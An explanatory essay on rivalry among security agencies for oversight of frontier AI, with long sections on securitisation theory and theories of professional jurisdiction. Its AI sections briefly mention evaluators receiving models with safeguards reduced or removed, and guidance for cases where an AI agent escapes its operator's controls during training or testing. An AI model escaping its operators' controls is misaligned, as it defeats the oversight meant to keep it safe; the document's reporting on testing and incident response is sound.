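# How security agencies compete for oversight of frontier AI

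## What do security agencies compete for when they claim oversight of AI?

A security agency is an intelligence, police, military or cyber defence body whose main task is to protect a state or its public from threats. The law seldom settles in advance which agency should deal with a new kind of threat, so several tend to claim it, and civilian ministries often do too. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent case. Since 2023, governments have begun to examine the most capable AI models for dangers such as help with hacking or with chemical weapons. Competition to examine these models may affect what governments tell the public about AI threats, how they design their testing bodies, and who sees a new model before its release. The size of the effect is hard to judge, partly because much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

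Security agencies want access to the most capable models, as one case shows. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a language model that can find complex software flaws and, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, work out how to exploit them. Anthropic kept it off general sale. It gave access to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two unnamed sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems, was already using the model, even though its parent department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through their country's AI Security Institute. Later that month Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported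 that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had the model too, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, did not.

American law does not specify which agencies a company in Anthropic's position should let in, for how long or on what terms, so the company has to choose.

### The model, the test and the secrecy

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, explains "frontier" as "leading-edge". A model stops being a frontier model once enough newer models surpass it.

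Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release. A model may be able to break into a network but refuse when asked, so a tester who wants to measure that ability has to get past the refusal. Developers therefore often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. For a few weeks, the testing agency may hold a more dangerous version than the public will ever get, which is one reason the choice of agency matters to the company.

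An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced models, usually without power to regulate them. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a presidential order for agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing. Here, CAISI refers to the American institute under all three names.

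Governments classify information, or mark it as secret, when its disclosure could damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. Tests of an AI model's hacking skill are obvious candidates for classification, because good test questions may draw on software flaws that the government knows about and its adversaries do not.

Keeping a test's questions private is a weaker form of secrecy than classifying the test, though the two are easily confused. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test it had developed with CAISI, with 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale's policy head said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the questions must be kept from models because models learn any test that circulates widely. Scale still announced the test and published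 overall results for roughly 30 frontier models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, with the best at about 67%. A classified test can hide the pass mark and the result as well as the questions. Test makers do need to keep questions from developers, but that need does not by itself require a classified test.

### The stakes

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order is a good guide to what security agencies compete for because it deals with several of these things separately.

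The most obvious thing agencies compete for is early access to models. An agency that gets a flaw-finding model before everyone else can repair its own networks while attackers still lack the tool, or can look for ways into other networks. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reported that the original draft of the order called for up to 90 days' access before a model's release. The signed order has a voluntary arrangement for up to 30 days' access before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which may happen well before the public release.

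Agencies also compete for authority to set the test, because whoever writes it has some say in what counts as a threat. A benchmark measures only the dangers its designers include. The order provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and a model that could coach a novice through making a nerve agent might pass it. CAISI's official remit, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity.

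The power to judge a test's result is separate from the job of running the test. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the benchmark together, but the NSA director, after consulting others, determines when a model becomes a "covered frontier model", the official label for one with especially advanced hacking ability. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the label or contest a benchmark it is not allowed to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order's text supports the facts behind both criticisms, since it contains no appeal, but it also attaches no penalty to the label.

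Influence over release is less tangible than the other things agencies compete for. The order rules out a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking releases under the testing agreements CAISI signed in May 2026, but that their reviews could shape how and when models reach the public. For example, a tester who reports a serious weakness two weeks before launch gives the company a strong reason to wait. Outsiders can rarely measure this influence, because a company that moves a launch date may have had other reasons.

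Agencies also care who controls publication, because a finding can be valuable either as a public document or as a secret. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* raised press reports that CAISI had received instructions to stop publishing its results. Budd argued that open findings help every other researcher, and he praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that publication had stopped. It cannot have stopped immediately, though, because NIST's page on CAISI lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the first report of the instruction.

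Agencies usually compete for budget and staff, but the sums here are small. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. It hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed putting a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence instead. Overseeing AI is a modest addition for an agency that already has money and cleared staff, but it is nearly all of CAISI's work.

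Finally, agencies compete to be companies' main contact in government. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. The agency in that position hears about a new model first, and other agencies have to go through it or contact companies directly, as many have done. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described many conversations with frontier developers. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that by December company representatives were discussing their next steps with the administration, and the Director of National Intelligence was leading a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy.

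An agency can win one of these without winning the others. In April the NSA reportedly had access to Mythos without any formal authority to issue judgments about it. CAISI had testing agreements with developers but, some weeks later, may not have been free to publish its findings.

### What each kind of agency brings

Intelligence agencies collect secret information about foreign powers and other threats. Their legal powers mostly concern whom they may watch and how, and do not include a general power to order a software company to submit its product for testing. They contribute to testing their knowledge of how hostile states break into networks, as well as staff with security clearances and secure rooms in which to use that knowledge.

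Police forces and prosecutors are the only bodies on the list that can search people, seize their property, and arrest and charge them, usually with a court's approval. They learn from victims and from the machines they seize, so their information tends to concern harm that has already happened. The June order reflects this by directing the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under the federal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. It gives prosecutors no named part in testing the models.

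Armed forces fight and defend their own networks under a chain of command and the laws of war. Their power over AI developers is that of a very large customer. Defense One reports that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on certain military uses. A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. This kind of power has little to do with whether a model is safe for the public.

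Cyber defence bodies protect networks and organise repairs. CISA can issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow, but with private companies it relies mostly on advice and cooperation. Operators of hospitals, banks and utilities tell it about problems they are having. The order divides even cyber defence among several bodies. One committee is responsible for national security systems, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) for its own systems, and CISA for the civilian agencies. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that sorts newly found software flaws and gets patches to the people who need them. Some countries divide the work differently; Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

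A civilian standards body such as NIST cannot compel anyone. It develops ways to measure things and writes standards that companies adopt because they find them useful. It relies on its technical skill and on companies' willingness to show it what they would not show a regulator. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 voluntary evaluations, some of models not yet released. Its agreements allow testing in classified settings, but it depends on other agencies for intelligence about foreign hackers.

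### Using AI, defending against it and overseeing its makers

An agency can claim at least three different roles in AI, and claiming one does not mean claiming the others. Officials and reporters often speak of an agency's "role in AI" as if there were only one.

Agencies compete first for use of the models. US Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks, wants the strongest models for attack and defence, and is building systems that let its operators switch between suppliers, including Chinese ones. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said that in part the military's purpose is to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous". Agencies also test the models they use, as any careful buyer would. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress called for testing standards for publicly available models that intelligence agencies host on classified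 systems, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. Those tests protect the agencies but do not make them supervisors of the companies.

Defending against other people's use of AI can involve working with network owners rather than AI developers. In December 2026, the NSA urged agencies that run national security systems to upgrade their encryption because discoveries by AI developers and advances in quantum computing could weaken it, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. The advice contained no requests for the developers.

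Oversight means judging the developers' own models or conduct: CAISI's evaluations, say, or the NSA director's label.

The word "access" obscures whether an agency wants to use AI models, defend networks or oversee developers. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August. Defense One pointed out that he could have meant several things: using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside government systems, or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. None of these amounts to inspecting a developer. Users, defenders and overseers are all interested in some of the same tests, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network, but they differ in what they are allowed to do with the results.

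The NSA does all three. According to Defense One's summary of New York Times reporting, current and former officials said the agency was trying Mythos on the defences of American military networks and assessing how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Its director also decides which models count as dangerous, so the agency judges the risks of a technology whose offensive capabilities it uses. People who use a hacking tool every day probably know best what it can do, but they also have a reason to want more of it.

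### Rivalry without bad faith

Agencies can gain from their claims about AI without lying, and showing how an agency gains from a claim does not refute it. The Next Web reported that in the American dispute of spring 2026, security officials argued that a model able to find and exploit flaws on its own should go to intelligence agencies before release, and that Commerce officials replied that companies would stop volunteering their models if those agencies ran the tests. Both groups could be right. People tend to see the dangers they have learned to look for in their work and to believe that their own office would handle them best. Sociological and political theories of agency rivalry mostly start from this tendency rather than from deceit.

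Competing agencies also work together, because each has something the others lack. Evaluators from across the government take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. In the same letter that defended CAISI's right to publish, Budd praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the two work together. In October 2026, the NSA announced joint guidance from its Super Intelligence Security Center, CAISI and CISA (NSA, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the guidance as ten voluntary practices for developers to use when an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing. The three bodies could agree on these practices without reopening the question of who labels the model.

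## How do sociologists explain rivalry between security agencies?

By the time a political leader announces a new security threat in a speech, several agencies may have been working on it, and arguing over it, for years. Scholars disagree about whether to study such speeches or the agencies. Those who study the agencies, mostly using ideas from French sociology, explain more about why the agencies compete.

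### Threats that leaders announce

Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat. *Moving Forward Together* (Bourbeau, 2014) summarises the best-known account, by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the leading members of the Copenhagen School. In their account, a speaker declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as a nation, and asks for emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The declaration is a "speech act", meaning that saying the words performs an action, just as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

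Such a declaration succeeds only if the speaker has enough authority and uses the familiar language of danger and survival, and the audience accepts the claim. Balzacq (2015) gives the example of George W. Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans of his view of Saddam Hussein. If most Americans had not accepted it, the Copenhagen School would count Bush's speeches as only an attempt at securitisation.

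This approach lets a researcher study securitisation without first deciding whether the threat is real. It is less helpful for studying agencies, because it deals mostly with what ministers, members of parliament and their opponents say. A minister who warns of a threat has probably read a briefing, and someone in an agency chose what went into it. In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) criticise the Copenhagen School for neglecting the daily work and technology that give such warnings their force. They add that officials often justify security measures as routine, without mentioning an emergency.

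### Field, capital and habitus

The French political sociologist Didier Bigo, who co-wrote *Security Practices*, starts his analysis with the officials. He thinks security consists largely of routine bureaucratic decisions and need not involve urgency or survival. He often writes "(in)securitisation" because he believes attempts to produce security also produce insecurity. For example, a new checkpoint may stop an attacker, but it may also make people who pass it every day think they have something to fear.

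Bigo takes his main terms from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. For Bourdieu, a field is a set of related positions whose holders compete with unequal resources for the same stakes. Balzacq and colleagues compare it to a magnetic field, because the stakes attract people, and to a battlefield, because some invade their neighbours' territory while others retreat. Members of a field also have power over outsiders, who find it hard to dispute claims that rest on specialist knowledge. A police force and a military intelligence service are in the same field if both want to lead on counter-terrorism, even if their staff never meet.

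Capital is a resource that gives its holder power in a field. It includes money, expertise, contacts and recognised authority, so a small agency may compete successfully with a rich one if ministers trust its judgement. The value of a resource depends on the field. For example, a long record of convictions will probably impress prosecutors more than generals.

Habitus is Bourdieu's word for the lasting dispositions that people acquire from training and experience, which guide what they do without much thought. Because their training differs, a detective may look for suspects when people cross a border illegally, while an intelligence analyst looks for a network. Balzacq and colleagues, following the political scientist Vincent Pouliot, stress that behaviour can serve a goal without anyone consciously aiming at it. Bigo therefore need not assume that an agency is being deceitful when its account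 of a threat serves its own interests.

### How agencies turn a problem into a threat

Bigo applied these ideas to European policing and migration, where he saw an old division of labour between police and armies breaking down. According to Balzacq and colleagues, most Western states gave crime and public order to the police during the nineteenth century and kept their armies for wars abroad, partly because they feared military coups. The division was never complete. France still has the gendarmerie, a police force with military status, and European armies continued to police the colonies. But the division was fairly clear during the Cold War until the 1970s, when police forces began to work more often across borders against terrorism and organised crime. Armies, meanwhile, took on peacekeeping missions that resembled police work and, in many countries, counter-terrorism at home.

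Bigo's mechanism starts when an agency's old mission shrinks or a new problem appears. The end of the Cold War left intelligence services and parts of the armed forces without their main opponent. Some of them looked for a new role, and migration was one of the problems they could take on.

Agencies then redefine the problem as one they know how to handle. Migration raises questions about work, housing and family life, but a police force mostly has tools for checking identities and tracking suspects. Bourbeau found, for example, that France's detention centres for migrants had procedures and codes of conduct strikingly similar to those of prisons, as if officials had applied the solution for crime to migration.

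Several agencies do this at once, so they compete over the ranking of threats. An agency that gets its speciality near the top has a better claim to money and missions. It can also use authority it earned elsewhere. For example, a service known for catching terrorists is taken seriously when it warns about people-smugglers. Officials come to treat terrorism, organised crime and illegal entry as points on one line, which scholars call the "security continuum". Rival agencies can fight over who should lead and still agree that the danger is grave, because none of them benefits from playing it down.

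Shared technology makes the ranking hard to undo. The Schengen Information System is a database for police, border guards and immigration officials across Europe's passport-free area. *Migration Control in Europe After 9/11* (Boswell, 2007) reports that in 2003 it held over a million records on people, most of them alerts about foreigners whom border guards should turn away. Convicted and suspected criminals were in the same category as people who had only broken immigration rules, including many rejected asylum seekers. Once many countries have built their procedures around a category like that, no single minister can easily change it. Officials who work through European bodies may also avoid scrutiny by their national parliaments and courts, a tactic that the political scientist Virginie Guiraudon calls "venue-shopping".

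The databases have multiplied since. In *The socio-genesis of a guild of “digital technologies” justifying transnational interoperable databases* (2020), Bigo describes systems and projects for recording when travellers enter and leave, checking them before they arrive and scoring how suspicious they are. He argues that the specialists behind these systems now form their own guild, which would make them a new competitor in the field.

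Finally, politicians inherit what the agencies have built. Bourbeau's figures for France fit this step well. France detained about 3,900 migrants in 1992 and 5,000 in 1996. Lionel Jospin's Socialist government took office in 1997. Jospin spoke of migration in rather positive terms, yet the number detained passed 7,000 in 1998. In February 2001 the freighter East Sea ran aground on the Riviera with 910 Kurdish migrants on board. Within hours the authorities had turned a nearby military base into a detention centre, although Jospin made no speech about a threat to the nation.

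Bigo compares the resulting mixture of internal and external security to a Möbius strip, a twisted band whose inside can't be told from its outside. The police and the army remain separate, with their own uniforms and missions. Balzacq and colleagues go further and attribute the blurring more to struggles between agencies than to any dramatic change in crime or cross-border violence.

Bigo and his collaborators studied the agencies' history and staff, including how the staff use technology and what they believe. *Mapping the European Field of Security Professionals* (Olsson, Bigo and Bonditti, 2010) charted the field across Europe. This research can show which agencies work together and how the boundaries between professions have moved. It is much harder to show that rivalry moved those boundaries, because the security problems the agencies dealt with were changing at the same time. Bello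 (2022), in *The spiralling of the securitisation*, also thinks that societies construct migration crises through inflamed reactions, but in her account the reactions follow from real movements of people displaced by conflict. Researchers also cannot observe how Europe would have changed after the Cold War if the agencies had not competed.

### Secrets that agencies share

*Shared secrecy in a digital age and a transnational world* explains how agencies can compete with one another and still exchange secrets. Bigo defines secrecy as restricted sharing, in which a limited circle has the information and keeps others out. The rules of access hide part of a document's content but reveal that the document exists. They also rank the insiders, since one official reads a whole report and another gets it with a few lines missing. Bigo thinks that this ranking matters more to insiders' working lives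 than the barrier between them and the public.

Bigo thinks the power of secrecy comes mainly from the recognised right to know. Discovering a secret rarely changes a situation by itself, but someone who can claim to know things he may not reveal has an advantage in any argument, because the others have to trust him. Bigo quotes David Omand, a former head of GCHQ: "If all knowledge is power, secret knowledge is turbo-charged power." Omand was also warning that agencies that use secrets to win influence with leaders may promise too much, as he thinks they did over Iraq's weapons. The power also depends on belief, so it vanishes if other officials decide that the secret is not worth knowing.

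By this reasoning, officials who classify a test of an AI model also decide which of their colleagues can dispute the result.

Bigo uses "coopetition" to describe how agencies collaborate on some subjects and compete on others, or do both on the same subject. Their alliances often cross borders. Agencies that intercept communications have "natural counterparts" abroad, with similar techniques and professional habits. Bigo reports that in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Italy, agencies seem to exchange more with foreign counterparts than with agencies in their own country that gather information by other means. Britain may be different because, at least according to Omand, its Joint Intelligence Committee brings the agencies together.

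Much of the evidence comes from leaks. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA showed how much the English-speaking allies known as the Five Eyes share, but also that there are limits. The NSA marks some material NOFORN, which keeps foreign partners from seeing it. In 2014, WikiLeaks published CIA advice to its operatives on avoiding border controls in allied European countries. These leaks reveal a good deal about relations between allies, but Bigo relies on his own group's research for his cautiously worded claim that agencies of the same country trust one another less.

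### Migration after 11 September 2001

Boswell checked press coverage and official statements in Britain, Germany, France, Spain and the European Union after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and found that the link between terrorism and migration control had largely failed to take hold. This contradicted the common view that governments had used terrorism to justify tougher migration control. The attacks had looked like an easy case for theories of securitisation, because politicians had a frightening event to point to, the agencies had an opportunity, and many Europeans already worried about migration.

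Some ministers did try to link terrorism to migration. David Blunkett, the British Home Secretary, insisted that his country would not "offer hospitality to terrorists", and his German counterpart, Otto Schily, wanted to deport asylum seekers suspected of terrorism immediately. But from late 2001 terrorism almost disappeared from European debates about irregular migration. This is most surprising in Spain, where most of the suspects in the Madrid bombings of March 2004 were Moroccan and Morocco was also the main source of irregular migrants. Days after the attack the new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, announced that migration policy would concentrate on the labour market. In 2005 his government gave legal status to more than 700,000 migrants, of whom Moroccans were the largest group.

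Boswell offers two explanations. The first is that the facts did not fit a link between migrants and terrorism. The public pictured terrorists as well-funded fanatics in sleeper cells, which hardly matched the image of destitute migrants in boats, and many suspects turned out to be Europeans. A British review committee reported in 2003 that almost 30% of the past year's terrorism suspects were British, as were nearly half the people of interest to the authorities. Border controls could do little about them, and the committee feared that deporting the foreign suspects would only move the danger abroad. The second explanation is that governments wanted foreign workers, students and tourists, and had little reason to frighten voters about them.

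Bigo's account fits the use of databases much better, because there security agencies extended their reach through technology with little public campaigning. Nine days after the attacks, European ministers were already discussing wider access to the Schengen Information System for counter-terrorism. A draft law of January 2005 reserved a new database of visa applications for asylum, immigration and visa authorities, but by March the ministers had concluded that counter-terrorism bodies should have access too. According to Boswell, Bigo would not have expected the influence to run in the direction it did, with the agencies using the tools of migration control to look for terrorists. She saw little sign that they had changed migration control itself.

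Boswell's explanation is that organisations want to avoid uncertainty and blame, and do not always want more power. A surveillance agency may want as much information as it can get, but an immigration service has conflicting orders: keep people out, let workers in, and preserve good relations between ethnic groups. Better data might only expose its failures. Blunkett described the Home Office, which he had run, as "reactive, an absorber of punishments", and Boswell suggests that this passivity can help a department cope with impossible demands. Its officials may then prefer to keep security agencies at a distance. Bigo does distinguish surveillance professionals from the police, judges and prison guards who act on their information, but Boswell thinks he makes too little of the difference.

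Her evidence on public debate is strong, because she can name the ministers and date the statements. Her argument about immigration officials rests mostly on theories of organisations and descriptions of one British department, and she presents it only as something that may happen.

Lahav (2013) reads the period differently, writing that the aftermath of the attacks reinforced existing links between immigration, crime and security. Some of the disagreement is about scope, since Lahav discusses advanced democracies in general, and Boswell accepts that American border control became markedly more focused on security. Boswell's finding that politicians had little use for a threat is also limited to its period, around 2004, and had ceased to hold a decade later. Ceccorulli (2018) argues in *Back to Schengen* that after the large arrivals of 2015 the EU itself led a securitisation of the passport-free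 area.

### Do elected politicians matter more than Bigo allows?

Bourbeau argues that a theory confined to security professionals misses the ministers and journalists who did much to portray migration publicly as a threat in France in the early 1990s. In November 1991 the interior minister, Philippe Marchand, called uncontrolled migration a threat to France's fundamental national interest. Charles Pasqua, who took over the ministry in 1993, warned that clandestine immigration could make national cohesion explode. Editorials in *Le Figaro*, a conservative newspaper, called for a "new form of war" against immigration. Yet asylum applications in France had fallen from 61,000 in 1989 to 29,000 in 1992, although the comparison is imperfect because the ministers were mostly talking about irregular migration, which is very hard to count.

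He also argues that Bigo explains continuity better than change. Routine can explain why a practice lasts through several governments, but it is less useful for explaining a sudden turn such as President Nicolas Sarkozy's speech in Grenoble in July 2010. About ten days after riots there, Sarkozy blamed 50 years of poorly regulated immigration and proposed taking French citizenship away from immigrants who endangered the lives of police officers.

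Bigo's defenders can answer from the same French history, because the law of July 1992 on the detention of migrants recognised something that officials were already doing. Bourbeau accepts this, but he would rather ask how speeches and routines reinforce each other than keep arguing over which comes first. That seems the right question for rivalry between agencies. Agencies can shape what a minister hears, but the minister can also take a task from one agency and give it to another, and agencies that want the task have to argue in terms the minister will accept.

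### Could any evidence count against the theory?

A more serious worry is that almost any outcome can be made to fit the theory. Cooperation between two agencies can be taken as evidence that they belong to the same field, but so can a quarrel, since a field is a place of struggle. A minister who talks about a threat can be said to give cover to existing practices, and one who keeps quiet to show that the practices no longer need it. The theory can also accommodate resistance. openDemocracy's *Global preventive security and its unbearable lightness* describes different social worlds as blending only on the surface, while each resists the guilds of security professionals in its own way. Bourbeau makes a related complaint that scholars of routine give little guidance on how to tell a security practice from an ordinary political one.

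Balzacq and colleagues call the field a "heuristic device", a tool for revealing relations between agencies that are not immediately apparent. If it is only a tool, the objection is much weaker, because nobody expects a tool to be true or false. But a researcher who uses the idea of a field to look for rivalry will probably find some, and will still need separate evidence that the rivalry caused anything.

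A better defense of Bigo is that parts of his theory could be proved wrong. If agencies exchanged more information with their domestic rivals than with similar agencies abroad, he would be mistaken about shared secrecy, although outsiders can seldom count the exchanges. He also expects agencies to describe new problems in terms of the skills they already have, and to want the work. Boswell's reluctant immigration officials would be a counterexample if somebody documented them turning down data or powers. In the case of AI, a counterexample would be a signals intelligence agency with many hackers telling ministers that the gravest danger was biological and that a health ministry should get the money.

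## What do theories of bureaucracies and professions predict?

Bigo expects security agencies to want new work. More general theories of professions and government departments also allow for agencies that turn work down, but they differ on why.

### How a group claims a task

In his 1988 book *The System of Professions*, the American sociologist Andrew Abbott asked how doctors, lawyers, accountants and others came to control the work they do. He called this control jurisdiction, meaning a recognised claim to a particular task, whether or not it is written into law. Professions compete for jurisdiction, so one's gain is often another's loss. A later review of the book, also called *The system of professions*, gives the example of psychotherapists, who took over work from the clergy.

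Abbott borrowed his description of professional work from medicine. In his account, a group diagnoses a problem by sorting it into a category it knows, infers what might help, and then treats it. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgery for older people, quotes his summary that an occupation must be able to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it".

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that may be able to break into computer networks, and three government bodies want to test it first. All three could run much the same test, but each sees a different problem. A standards body sees a measurement problem, because nobody knows how often the model succeeds. It compares the model with others on the same tasks and publishes a method that developers can use to check their safeguards. A signals intelligence agency sees a threat from hostile states. It compares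 the model's attacks with those of foreign hackers it has watched, and it wants to repair government networks before the release. A police force sees a tool for extortion gangs. It reasons from past cases and wants the developer to keep records that could identify a criminal user.

Abbott thought abstract knowledge gives a group its best chance of expanding. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he points out that medicine had recently taken over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. Doctors could do this because they could stretch their general idea of illness to cover new cases. *A Disputed Hegemony*, on Dutch neurosurgery between 1930 and 1952, uses the same idea that a profession wins a task by redefining the problem, much as Bigo's security agencies did with migration. A standards body with a general theory of measurement can claim next year's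 chemistry test as well as this year's cyber test, while a team that only knows how to run one set of hacking exercises has a much weaker claim once those exercises are out of date.

Groups press their claims in law, in public and in the workplace. In the hypothetical case, the signals agency might ask for a statute, the police chief might warn the public about extortion, and the standards body might begin testing because its engineers have the developer's trust. Success in one setting can help in another. Abbott wrote that American professions use public opinion to build the power that later gets them legal protection.

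The law can be a poor guide to who does the work. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), an early statement of his theory, Abbott studied lawyers' complaints about unqualified competitors in England and two American states. Between 1937 and 1944, American lawyers reached national agreements with insurance adjusters, estate agents, accountants and others about who could do what. Abbott paid little attention to these agreements because they had little to do with daily practice and members of the other occupations had ignored similar state-level agreements. There is the same reason to doubt a memorandum between two security agencies until someone checks who runs the tests.

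Complaints can also mislead, because a group may lose work without a visible fight. In 1892 the president of the English Law Society observed that London merchants, tired of the High Court's delays and costs, had begun taking their disputes to arbitrators. A developer could likewise send its models to whichever agency tests them fastest, and the slower agency might not notice for some time.

### Six ways to settle the contest

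A settlement is an arrangement that ends or suspends a dispute over jurisdiction. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) describes the settlements Abbott distinguished: full jurisdiction and five more limited ones. Each would give the three bodies a different relationship to the unreleased model.

Under full jurisdiction, one body controls the whole task. If the signals agency had full jurisdiction, it would choose the questions, run the test and judge the result, and a contrary finding from the standards body would have no official standing. Most contests end in less than full jurisdiction because few full jurisdictions are available. Two groups can hold full jurisdiction over the same task, but Abbott considered this very rare.

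Under subordination, one group directs the work of others, as doctors traditionally directed nurses. The signals agency might decide what to test, borrow the standards body's engineers to run the tests, and ask the police for old case files. Abbott noticed that this division tends to blur in the workplace, because subordinates learn much of their superiors' job by watching them do it. After a few years the engineers might be able to run the whole test alone and might start saying that they can.

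A division of labour splits the task into interdependent parts of equal standing. The standards body could test the model on publicly known software flaws, the signals agency on secret ones, and the police on fraud and extortion, and the three could then report jointly. NDU Press (2015) described a similar arrangement for American cyber policy, in which the departments of homeland security, justice and defence had separate roles. Someone would still have to decide who tests whether a model can trick a ministry employee into giving up a password, since that is both a crime and a common method of espionage.

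A group has intellectual jurisdiction when it keeps control of the knowledge but lets others practise. The standards body might write the test, revise it and train the testers, while the signals agency and the police run it on their own computers. Kroezen and colleagues found a medical equivalent in "patient group directions", under which a nurse supplies a medicine on written terms set in advance by a team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses.

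Advisory jurisdiction is the weakest form of control. The standards body would run the test and own the result, but the signals agency would have a recognised right to interpret it. For example, the agency could warn that a model with a low score had found a flaw that was especially valuable to foreign hackers. Abbott thought that a group in this position is often either starting to take over another group's work or losing the last of its own. Secrecy could make the adviser stronger than Abbott thought, for the reasons Bigo gives.

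Under the remaining settlement, client differentiation, each group serves different clients. The standards body would test the model for hospitals and banks, the signals agency for the armed forces, and the police laboratory for detectives. Abbott treated this as a workplace arrangement, which the public may never hear about. The developer would have to submit its model three times and might get three different results.

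Kroezen and colleagues used these categories to compare nurse prescribing across countries, which is useful because the task stayed roughly the same while the settlements varied. They reviewed 124 publications and found that seven of the Western European and English-speaking countries they covered had let nurses prescribe medicines. Some gave nurses much the same authority as doctors, and others kept them under supervision. Nurses appeared to get wider rights where the pressure for change came from a wish for efficiency. A pattern in published accounts can't establish the cause, but it suggests asking who wanted an agency to have a task as well as which agency asked for it.

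### What Abbott leaves open

Abbott's theory is more useful for identifying contests than for predicting who wins them. According to the review of his book, he names many influences but gives no formula for weighing them. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, add that his idea of jurisdiction has no measurable parameters of its own. They had to supply six, including nurses' education and autonomy, to compare 31 European health systems. They also show that counting staff is not enough, since Sweden and Germany both have about three nurses for every doctor but Swedish nurses work much more independently.

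Applying Abbott's theory to agencies takes some care. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* interprets the theory as covering expert organisations as well as individual professionals, which makes it reasonable to apply it to agencies. But an agency employs people from several professions, who may disagree about what it should do. It also works for the government that settles disputes over jurisdiction. *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status* notes that professions adjust their claims to the legal framework a government creates. A government has more control over an agency, because a minister can move its task, staff and budget elsewhere.

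### Bargains between officials

*Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), by the political scientists Graham Allison and Morton Halperin, opens with the question of why North Vietnam attacked South Vietnamese cities during the Tet holiday of 1968. Allison and Halperin prefer to explain a government's action as the result of bargaining among officials who hold different posts, see different parts of the problem and have unequal influence. The result may be something that none of them wanted. Most answers to such questions instead treat a government as if it were one person with one purpose.

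Allison's book on the Cuban missile crisis, *Essence of Decision* (1971), gives an example of two agencies compromising over who does a job. In October 1962 the CIA and the US Air Force both wanted to fly the U-2 spy planes that were looking for missiles in western Cuba. They settled on Air Force pilots in CIA planes, and a flight on 14 October photographed the missile sites. The arrangement gave each agency something, though someone designing a reconnaissance service from scratch probably wouldn't have chosen it.

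Halperin also explained why an agency might refuse work. He used "essence" to mean the dominant group's view of what its organisation is for. Halperin, Clapp and Kanter argue in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (2006), the later edition of Halperin's book, that organisations defend the tasks that belong to their essence and often neglect the others. Air Force officers who saw combat flying as their service's purpose, for instance, had little enthusiasm for transporting the Army's soldiers. A signals agency whose leaders see it as a collector of foreign secrets may fight to get the unreleased model and then give the tedious work of scoring it to junior staff.

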